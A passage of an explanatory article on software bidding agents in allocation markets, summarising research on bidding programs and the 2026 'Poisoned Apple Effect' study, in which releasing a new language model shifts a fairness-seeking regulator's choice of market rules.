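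Proofs that an allocator is strategyproof don't cover this second layer of reports, because they assume each bid is the owner's own choice. But the gains require a narrow setting, in which the same bidders compete thousands of times for the same kind of item and their values stay constant. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller to lose less when there are many bidders whose values vary. They also cite an analysis in which the programs learned to bid truthfully after a long period of random bidding. An operator could build in such a period if it supplied the bidding software, but not if each airline or research group brought its own.

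### The Poisoned Apple effect

Software can also affect an allocation before anyone bids, if a regulator chooses the rules according to how bidders would behave under them. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates a regulator who wants the fairest result and chooses among several versions of a market. The versions differ in how long the parties can negotiate, whether they can exchange messages and what they know about each other. Two parties, Alice and Bob, then each pick a language model to act for them.

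In one bargaining example with four available models, the regulator picks market 4, where Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.00. Then a fifth model becomes available. If the regulator kept market 4, Alice would use the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976, so the regulator moves to market 8, where fairness is 0.990. Neither party uses the new model there, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues compare the new model to a poisoned apple because Alice could gain by releasing it even though no one uses it.

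The payoffs come from a dataset of 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion, in which 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made 587,000 decisions. For each type of game and each of two goals, fairness and efficiency, Shapira and colleagues added one model to every possible smaller set of models, which gave 53,079 comparisons. In the January 2026 draft, neither party went on to use the added model in about a third of the cases where one party gained and the other lost.

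These figures count opportunities, since nobody in the simulation decided to release a model. A company that wanted to release one would have to predict how its rival and the regulator would respond. The simulated regulator knows every payoff and changes the whole market for a small improvement in fairness, from 0.976 to 0.990 in the example. Real rule-makers move much more slowly, as the EU's long attempt to reform its slot rules shows. A slow regulator is harder to manipulate, but it leaves old rules in place when new software undermines them. In the January draft, a regulator that kept its original market after a release scored worse on its own goal in roughly 40% of cases.
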